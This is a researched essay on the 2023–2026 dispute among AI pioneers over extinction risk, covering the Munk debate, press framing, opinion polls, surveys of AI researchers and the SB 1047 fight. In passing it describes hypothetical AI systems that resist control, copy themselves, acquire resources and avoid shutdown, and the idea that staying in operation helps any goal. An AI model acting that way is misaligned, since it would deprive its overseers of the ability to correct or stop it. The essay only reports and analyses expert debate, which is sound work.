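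Von Wendt (2023), who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, describes the evening in detail in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. By his account, the two sceptics disagreed with each other almost as much as with their opponents. LeCun accepted that machines would one day surpass people, whereas Mitchell expected them to remain inferior for a long time and called the fears ungrounded speculation. Von Wendt also reported that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 50 per cent. Bengio wrote in to correct this, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI, not catastrophe, and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop. If a sympathetic and attentive listener misunderstood the figure, others in the hall probably did too.

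Before the debate, 67 per cent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 per cent against, and 92 per cent said they might change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The video of the debate shows a result of 61 to 39, but the organisers later published a final count of 64 to 36. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a win for LeCun and Mitchell on a three-point swing.

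A three-point swing shows very little. It is a net change, so it does not support the statement by Munk Debates (2023), introducing a news story about the vote, that only 3 per cent of the audience had changed their opinions. The totals would be the same if 3 per cent of the audience had switched sides or if 69 per cent had, with 36 per cent moving against the motion and 33 per cent in favour.

A modest difference in response rates could also have produced the entire swing without anyone changing their mind. If 70 per cent of the motion's supporters answered the email and 80 per cent of its opponents did, perhaps because opponents were keener to record a win, the second vote would contain 0.67 × 0.70 = 0.469 of the audience in favour and 0.33 × 0.80 = 0.264 against. That would put support at 64 per cent of the votes cast.

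The first vote is more informative. Two thirds of the audience accepted the motion before anyone had spoken, three weeks after the extinction statement. These people had chosen to attend a debate on AI, so the vote doesn't show what Canadians in general thought. But LeCun, who had equal time and equal credentials, did not visibly win over an audience that had said it could be persuaded.

### October: from machines to motives

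In late October Hinton, Bengio and 22 other academics and experts proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Days later Andrew Ng told the *Australian Financial Review* that big technology companies were lying about some AI risks to bring on strict regulation and shut out competitors. In his newsletter he wrote that his greatest fear was that "overhyped risks (such as human extinction)" would let lobbyists suppress open-source software.

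Hinton replied on X that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit a story about a Big Tech conspiracy. That is a good defense of his own sincerity, but it does not refute Ng, because companies can exploit a fear that other people sincerely hold. LeCun took a position between them. He wrote that he had not used the word "lying", and that he thought some technology leaders were truly worried, though wrong, and had "an unwarranted superiority complex". He also pointed out that one big company, meaning his employer, Meta, was releasing its models openly and not lying about existential risk.

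Around the same time, Hinton complained that LeCun, in treating the risk as tiny, gave great weight to his own opinion and hardly any to those of equally qualified experts. The argument has some force. If one expert puts a risk at 10 per cent and another puts it near zero, someone who trusts them equally should estimate about 5 per cent, which is still alarming when the risk is extinction. LeCun could answer that the experts who speak up about a danger are not a representative sample. Surveys would be needed to establish what researchers as a whole think.

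VentureBeat presented the exchange as a quarrel among four men "sometimes called 'godfathers'", which extended the title to Ng and put two men on each side. The article reports who was worried, who accused whom of what, and that everyone remained friends. LeCun had posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, commenting that "people can disagree about important things but still be good friends". The article has much less on why a machine might resist control or why LeCun thought it would not. This emphasis reflected the dispute itself, since by October the pioneers were arguing more about sincerity and regulation than about machines.

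### What reporters did with the label

Headlines about Hinton's resignation relied heavily on his nickname. *Fortune* had "‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google", *Smithsonian Magazine* had "The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers", and *Popular Science* had "‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers". None of the three contains his name, which most readers in 2023 would not have recognised. The nickname let them see at once why his resignation mattered.

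Six weeks later *Fortune* published Taylor (2023), *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, whose headline added that "one ‘A.I. godfather’" found an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous". The godfather was LeCun, but this headline also left him unnamed, so somebody who only skimmed headlines could have concluded that the man who quit Google in alarm had changed his mind by June. The headline also contrasted a neural-network pioneer with chief executives, whose fear of extinction is weak evidence about AI. Readers would have learned more from a headline that contrasted LeCun with Bengio.

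These are a few examples, and larger studies measure something different. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, eight American, five British and five Indian. The sites published an average of 132 such articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release and 842 a month in the six months after.

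A language-analysis program then labelled each of the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI with the kinds of situation it described, such as a statement, a warning or a risk. Warnings tripled as a share of the total. In 18 per cent of them, "AI" was part of the phrase describing who gave the warning, as in "AI experts warn". Sentences about people making statements and about leaders also became more common, and Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that experts and people in power came to play a larger part in the coverage. Part of the increase in statements, however, came from reporters beginning to quote chatbots.

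For each period, two people also read 200 sentences that the program had linked to danger. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Many of the new dangers were specific, such as email fraud and cheating in exams. But the share of sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, to 28 per cent by one reader's count and 30.5 per cent by the other's.

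The collection ends on 31 May 2023, so it covers one month after Hinton's resignation and one day after the extinction statement. Most of the change therefore reflects ChatGPT's arrival. The program identified kinds of situation, not people, so the results cannot show how many warnings came from Hinton or how often reporters wrote "godfather". Ryazanov and colleagues also left out paywalled newspapers, including the *New York Times*, which first reported Hinton's resignation.

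João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied AI coverage in the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, they found less simple enthusiasm than critics of the press had assumed. The newspapers treated AI's arrival as inevitable but its course as undecided, and described a struggle among governments, companies, experts and citizens. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama", in which journalists also take part. All three newspapers repeatedly compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

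The quarrel of 2023 is easy to describe as a drama, perhaps too easy, because a framework of actors and conflict will find drama in almost any news story. Magalhães argues that newspapers served the companies selling AI by presenting it as unavoidable, and that they should have given more room to people who wanted to resist it altogether. Hinton and LeCun both expect very capable AI to arrive, so a story that presents them as the two sides leaves those people out.

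### Polls around the warnings

Americans favoured caution before Hinton spoke. YouGov polls taken after the pause letter found 58 to 61 per cent in favour of a pause and 19 to 23 per cent against. In April Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults a similar question and, after weighting the answers to match the adult population, estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause and 25 per cent opposed it. Rethink Priorities is a research institute close to the effective altruism movement, in which many people take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

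The institute may have found lower support because its question mentioned that other technology leaders opposed the pause, but one of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition and still found 60 per cent support. Differences between the two samples could explain the gap just as well, as could the institute's reference to "some" leaders where a YouGov version had more than a thousand.

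On 2 and 3 June, days after the extinction statement appeared, Rethink Priorities showed it to 2,407 adults. It estimated that 59 per cent of Americans agreed with the statement, 26 per cent disagreed and 12 per cent were neutral. It also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, and 13 per cent of people said zero. The estimated median was about 15 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the average to 26 per cent. A headline that gives only one of these figures could therefore be accurate but misleading.

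The June survey also repeated an April question about how much people worried in daily life about AI's negative effects. Between the two surveys, Hinton had resigned and warned of extinction, and hundreds of experts had signed the statement. The comparison is the closest thing from that year to a before-and-after measurement of the warnings' effect. The share worrying "only a little bit" or less fell from 71 to 68 per cent. A randomly chosen June respondent had a 52 per cent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen April one, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

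The evidence is still rough because the surveys had no control group, daily worry is a demanding measure, and opinion may take longer than a month to respond. But the result suggests that most people who agreed with the sentence already held compatible views, and that the signatures gave them an occasion to express them. The April survey is consistent with this. Asked which of several dangers was most likely to cause human extinction, 4 per cent of respondents chose AI and 42 per cent nuclear war, although 70 per cent wanted a federal agency to regulate AI.

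A follow-up, Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked a new sample to explain their answers (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). Among those who disagreed, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more, often naming nuclear war or climate change. About 23 per cent did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22 per cent said it was not a threat yet. Nearly 9 per cent thought people would keep AI under control, the answer closest to LeCun's argument.

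The institute does not report disagreement among experts as a theme, and almost nobody seems to have been repeating a famous sceptic. LeCun may still have influenced some people without their mentioning it, since people do not always know why they hold an opinion. The wording also matters, because ranking AI beside nuclear war invites objections to the ranking, and some people who objected might still have wanted governments to act on AI.

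### Did fears of extinction crowd out present harms?

Other researchers objected to the warnings for a different reason from LeCun's. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of language models, lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper about those harms. Soon afterwards Google forced out Margaret Mitchell, who had led its AI ethics team with Gebru (and is not the Munk debater). In March 2023 the two women and two co-authors of that paper responded to the pause letter, arguing that regulators should deal with what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data, and not with imaginary digital minds.

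After Hinton resigned, Mitchell told the Associated Press that she was upset he had not spoken out during his decade at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She called it "a privilege" to skip over discrimination, hate speech and non-consensual pornography and worry about "something farther off". Part of her criticism concerns Hinton's record, not his argument, and he could be right about the future despite his silence about Gebru. Her charge that he skipped present harms is only partly fair, since fake images and lost jobs were prominent in his first interview.

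In June a *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public should weigh catastrophic risks, quotes this line and disputes it. Melanie Mitchell made the same complaint as *Nature* at the Munk Debate. Aidan Gomez, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind ChatGPT, thought talk of extinction was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". Unlike Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, Gomez had a commercial interest in calmer discussion, because he ran an AI company in which Hinton was an investor.

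The objection assumes that attention to one danger reduces attention to another. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this assumption in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

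In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group.

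| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and without the correction, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if all were false. The extinction headlines made people see AI as more capable of catastrophe, by about 7 per cent of the length of the scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms, and in the first study they increased it. In every group of the third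 study, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe.

Only one result supports the objection. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that present harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42. The P value after the correction was 0.051, just above the significance threshold, but that alone doesn't justify dismissing the result, since 0.051 and 0.049 are practically the same evidence. A better reason to doubt it is that the larger third study repeated the measurement and found a small rise.

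This evidence is limited. Participants read five headlines and answered immediately, in 2024, when many had already been hearing about doomsday for a year. They rated each danger on its own scale, so they could be more worried about everything at once, whereas Gebru and Mitchell were concerned with scarce resources. The experiments also varied the headlines' subject but not the person quoted, so they cannot show whether quoting a godfather would have changed the answers. Hoes qualified the finding in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

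*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the effects of describing AI in human terms, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effects on regulators' attention, research funding and the choice of experts. One version of the objection holds that talk of extinction inflates investment in AI and so draws attention from its harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) answers that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear, but accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could divert attention from present harms. Some funding for work on those harms continued in 2023. That August the Ford Foundation awarded the research institute that Gebru had founded $1.1 million over two years, after a grant of $1 million over three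 years in 2021.

Margaret Mitchell's complaint about who gets heard has better support. Ryazanov and colleagues cite an earlier study of 30 years of American and British news, in which the ten most cited AI scholars accounted for 70 per cent of the media space given to such experts, and women made up 6 per cent of the sample. That imbalance existed long before Hinton resigned, and the pioneers' dispute gave reporters another reason to interview men they already relied on.

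## 2016 to 2026: what surveys of the whole field show

Coverage of the disagreement between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun gives readers a fair picture of the field only if it reflects what the thousands of other AI researchers think.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. In October 2023 another team asked researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35 per cent chose a slower pace and 39 per cent a faster one. The field may well have moved towards Hinton and Bengio's view in those three years, but the two teams asked different people different questions, and researchers who want AI slowed may be more willing than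 others to answer a survey about it.

### Three rounds of the same questions

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the 2023 survey and two earlier ones, in 2016 and 2022. Each time it emailed people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the other two. In all three rounds, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist. Respondents then divided 100 per cent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad one.

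| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers who replied | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share wanting safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Hinton resigned from Google and hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement between the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the AI Impacts survey. These warnings do not seem to have changed the views of the pioneers' own colleagues much, at least in the first five months. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5 per cent, the mean fell from 14 to 9 per cent, and the share of researchers who put the chance at 10 per cent or more fell from 48 to 38 per cent. Support for more safety research had grown before the warnings and hardly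 changed after them. The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the added venues answered much like the others.

AI Impacts also asked 1,321 of the 2023 respondents, chosen at random, more directly how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2, because a minority gave very high figures. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent and LeCun's of near zero both fall within that range.

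A different group of 661 gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity, so it can't be likelier than all the ways together. Differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap, but naming a cause probably also made the outcome easier to imagine.

Kauk put the direct question, word for word, to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Surveys, experts or forecasters were mentioned in 18 per cent of the models' explanations, so Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. Anyone who asks several chatbots about the risk will therefore get similar answers to a question that divides human researchers.

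### Dietterich's objection

Newspapers reported that researchers in the 2023 survey saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. AI Impacts had invited about 20,000 people to take part, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who read the questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, because almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions raised extinction without specifying how it would happen.

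Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, though not to the exclusion of everything else. AI Impacts has taken money from effective altruism organisations, and critics suspected this had influenced the survey questions. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to kill everyone.

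Dietterich's complaint about the assumption looks weaker in light of the answers. Only the question about five outcomes assumed that such machines will exist. The direct questions about extinction did not, and they drew higher estimates. Depending on the version, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, against 38 per cent for the five-outcome question. Van Erven is right that the main question gave no mechanism, but the median doubled when AI Impacts supplied one, so more precise wording would not necessarily have produced lower estimates.

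Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and the survey's results support him. Respondents gave machines a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, but the same chance of being able to do every occupation only by 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Their answers also depended on how the question was asked. Those asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching that level put it 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities for fixed years gave answers that implied 34. Someone whose forecast shifts by decades with the phrasing has probably not worked out the chance of extinction to within a few percentage points either.

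Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher, ignored her survey invitation and suspected that other busy senior people did too, which would leave mostly junior researchers in the results. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that response rates were similar for most groups. They could not check whether worried people replied more often, because they don't know the opinions of people who didn't reply. If 30 per cent of a field is worried and worried people are twice as likely to reply, 46 per cent of the replies will come from worried people.

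### One thing that worries you most

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online and analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey; about 4 per cent gave usable answers. The survey asked respondents to name the one thing that most worried them about AI, and did not ask for probabilities. Only 3.4 per cent wrote something the team classed as existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

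O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the attention that extinction receives, and it does correct the impression that researchers think about little else. But they classed worries about alignment and control, human disempowerment, superintelligent systems and unspecified safety separately from extinction. These classes add another 8.6 per cent at most, since one answer could fall into several of them. The result also does not contradict the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry most about disinformation, which is already happening. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team's account for general readers, presents the answers as useful evidence of how researchers perceive risk, not as predictions.

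Tech Brew (2025) reported that 87 per cent of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, but only 29 per cent wanted it developed as quickly as possible and about 40 per cent did not.

### What a two-to-one split can show

The split among the three godfathers is weak evidence of what other researchers think. If the three had been drawn at random from a field in which a share *p* was worried, the chance that at least two of them were worried would be *p*³ (all three) plus 3*p*²(1 − *p*) (exactly two). That chance is about 0.22 if 30 per cent of the field is worried, 0.50 if half is, and 0.78 if 70 per cent is.

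A worried majority would therefore turn up in more than one lottery in five even if most of the field were unconcerned. The chance that exactly two of the three are worried is 0.189 if 30 per cent of the field is worried and 0.441 if 70 per cent is. A reader who initially thought the two percentages equally likely should, on learning that exactly two are worried, become 0.441 ÷ (0.441 + 0.189), or 70 per cent, confident in the higher one, so the result is only weak evidence. With 20 researchers drawn by lottery, a majority would be worried with probability 0.02 in the calmer field and 0.95 in the other, so a worried majority would nearly settle which figure was right.

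In October 2025 the news site The Conversation asked five experts whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025, *Does AI pose an existential risk?*). A reader who goes by the majority view could reach opposite conclusions from this panel and from the laureates.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are not a random sample of AI researchers. They won the Turing Award for deep learning, so they do not represent researchers in the rest of AI, and they are old friends who have influenced one another for decades, so their opinions are not independent. They are still a better sample than most lists of names in one respect, because they won the award before any of them was famous for a view on extinction. By contrast, 1,171 employees of AI companies chose to sign *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support tools for deliberately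 pacing automated AI development. That is an impressive number, but the list does not show how many of their colleagues read the statement and disagreed.

The example also divides researchers into worried and unworried, but whether the worried are a majority depends on the threshold. In the 2023 survey, 58 per cent gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, and 38 per cent gave it at least 10 per cent.

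### Whether sceptics know the arguments

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool without goals of its own, which people can switch off if it misbehaves, or as an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. LeCun's disagreement with Hinton and Bengio is similar, so it reflects a real division among researchers.

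The division is loose, though. Field linked two opinions whenever their correlation reached 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are overstated. Those figures add up to 120 per cent, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both.

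Most respondents knew little about AI safety research. Field found that 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. It is the technical term for Hinton's and Bengio's point that staying in operation helps a system achieve almost any goal. Field's abstract gives the share who had heard of it as only 21 per cent, which does not match the paper's table. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas, and Field concludes that safety researchers need to explain the basics better.

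That may be right, but people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. About a tenth of the sample also worked in AI safety, many of them recruited through a fellowship programme in Cambridge. Ten or so very worried people who know the literature could produce much of the pattern by themselves. People who know the arguments are also not always persuaded by them. LeCun argued with Russell about the coffee-fetching robot in 2019 and has understood the argument for years without accepting it.

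### Who counts as an expert

In 2024 the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 American AI authors and more than 5,000 members of the public. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of these experts and 17 per cent of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Many experts are both hopeful and worried. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68 per cent thought a good outcome more likely than a bad one, but nearly half of that group gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. A debate between one optimist and one pessimist doesn't represent that group's view.

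Estimates vary far more with the kind of person asked.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI specialists in the same project | The same | 3% |
| 15 specialists in existential risk, same project | The same | 4.75% |
| 524 machine-learning researchers, 2019 | An extremely bad long-run outcome | 2% |
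| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on AI risk | Much the same | 50% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the Harvard figure, taken before the event began, and attributes the difference from the 2023 survey partly to self-selection, since the people in the hall had chosen to spend their time on the subject.

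Self-selection affects the specialists too, because people often take up the study of AI risk when they are already alarmed. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but their threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, far short of extinction. Some current and former employees of AI companies give higher estimates. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, at more than 10 per cent within a decade, and Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50 per cent with no time limit. Ordinary AI researchers are not a neutral panel either, since people who expect the technology to end badly may be less inclined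 to build it.

Researchers' silence also doesn't show that they are confident. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, explains that researchers learned to avoid predictions after earlier overpromising gave the field a bad reputation. Some now say, when asked, that AI will soon surpass people at every cognitive task, but seem to live as before.

### Building and forecasting

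In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring the two kinds of expert closer together. It recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups read each other's best arguments and debated them with a moderator, the worried group for a median of 31 hours and the sceptics for 80. The worried group's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent.

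The institute also looked for questions whose answers might change people's minds. The most informative one was whether independent testers would find an AI before 2030 that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The average gap between a worried participant and a sceptic was 22.7 percentage points, and learning the answer would have narrowed it by only 1.2. Most of the disagreement concerned the longer term. The sceptics expected human-level AI to take much longer, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts the end of a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The worried group thought the extraordinary claim was that people would survive alongside machines more intelligent than themselves.

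The sceptics' view of timing was common among researchers then. In a survey for the AAAI's 2025 report on the future of the field, 76 per cent of 475 respondents agreed with LeCun that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, according to The Decoder. But language models have improved a great deal since, and *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* notes that it is now very hard to find a concrete task that researchers are sure AI will not soon do.

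Neither superforecasters nor AI researchers have a track record that settles whom to believe. Superforecasters earned their record on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to learn from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that AI researchers necessarily lack a track record in predicting general AI. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research, "not AI forecasting". The researchers' collective forecast for when machines will outperform people at everything moved from 2060 to 2047 between two surveys 14 months apart.

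Skill in building AI helps answer only part of the question of whether AI will cause human extinction. The probability depends on whether developers will build machines far more capable than people, whether those machines would resist control, and whether companies and governments would notice and stop in time. A career spent on neural networks gives more insight into how the machines work than into how rival companies or governments behave under pressure. Yet LeCun's reassurance depends partly on engineers declining to build what they cannot make safe, and Hinton's and Bengio's alarm depends partly on companies failing to change course. A historian of the arms race or a former regulator may know as much about those points as any of the three.

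## 2023 to early 2026: rival experts before lawmakers

Lawmakers seldom see a survey of a whole field. They hear from people who write to them, testify or come to meetings. From 2023, those people included Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Fei-Fei Li, who sometimes took opposite sides on the same bill. A politician who quotes one of them may already have decided, so judging the expert's influence requires looking at the order of events and the other pressures on the politician.

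### A prime minister quotes the extinction statement

In March 2023 the British government published plans for AI that included no new law. Its tone had changed by 24 May, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and their joint account listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later the three executives signed the extinction statement, along with Hinton and Bengio. Sunak said the government was looking at it very carefully, and in June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

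In a speech on 26 October Sunak quoted the statement and credited it to hundreds of leading AI experts. He told people not to lose sleep over the risk, since some experts thought it would never happen, but said that a risk this serious deserved preparation even if it was unlikely. The speech is a clear example of the statement reaching policymakers, and Sunak described the disagreement more fairly than most headlines had. But the company heads had been to Downing Street before the statement came out, and Sunak had his own reasons for wanting Britain to lead on something new. Hinton and Bengio's support let him present the warning as the opinion of scientists as well as executives, but we can't tell how much else it added.

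Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union at the summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The text refers to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but not to extinction.

American senators also heard from the pioneers, but less came of it. Bengio told a Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 that AI with human abilities might be only years away, and asked for regulation and much more safety research. In September the subcommittee's leaders proposed an independent body to license developers of powerful models, though OpenAI's Sam Altman had already suggested licensing to them in May. LeCun defended open models before the Senate intelligence committee, also in September. In December Bengio and Ng both attended a closed Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios". The bipartisan plan that followed in May 2024 asked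 for $32 billion a year for AI innovation and proposed no licensing system.

### What California's bill required

California came much closer to passing a law. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and $100 million to train. A developer would have had to publish a safety plan, test whether its model could cause "critical harm", hire an outside auditor every year, and keep the ability to shut the model down. Critical harm meant mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, for example from a biological weapon or an attack on the power grid. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care if such harm occurred. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and set up a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers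 and start-ups.

Wiener softened the bill as it moved through the legislature. KQED's *California Blinks* reports that he dropped a planned oversight division and the attorney general's power to sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe happened. Anthropic, whose advice he took on several points, eventually said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Wiener told KQED that the bill dealt with harms "people are trying to perpetrate today", and the case for it did not depend on Hinton being right about machines taking over. A legislator could have agreed with LeCun about superintelligence and still wanted companies to check whether their models helped people build weapons. But most of the argument about the bill resembled the argument about extinction, with much the same people on each side.

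### Two godfathers for the bill, a third and a godmother against

Li (2024) made the best-known case against the bill in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, published in *Fortune* on 6 August. She argued that developers could not predict every misuse of their models and would become defensive if the law held them liable. She also said the required "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would not build on software that its developer might switch off. She expected university researchers, who rely on open models, to suffer most, and she objected that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes.

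Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) replied the next day in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They pointed out that it required no licence and no government permission before training or release, and that companies would assess their own risks. They added that AI systems capable of catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops or hairdressers. The four signers also relied on their standing. They described themselves as among the experts who understood these systems best, and Bengio and Hinton put "Turing Award winner" under their names.

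Nine days after Li's article, Bengio (2024) answered her in the same magazine with *California’s AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. He wrote that the shutdown rule applied only to models still under the developer's control, a limit the drafters had included to protect open source. A developer that had released a model for anyone to download did not have to be able to switch off the copies.

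Bengio read the bill's text correctly, so Li's most alarming claim was wrong, but her broader worry was more reasonable. Mozilla president Mark Surman told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*, 2024) that a developer who had tested a model properly might still be liable after someone else modified it. The bill partly addressed this by making anyone who spent more than $10 million adapting a model responsible for the result. If they spent less, the original developer remained responsible, so releasing a very large model openly would have carried more legal risk than before. Bengio accepted that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024. He thought voters' representatives should decide whether the openness was worth the danger, while Li thought the loss to universities and small companies was too great.

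LeCun objected more bluntly. In a post on 12 July, which Fortune reproduced, he called the regulation "ignominious" and said it would essentially kill open-source AI. He was praising an article in which Ng mainly argued that governments should regulate uses of AI rather than the general-purpose technology, much as they regulate uses of electric motors. Bengio answered, in effect, that nobody can recall an open model after a criminal has found a use for it.

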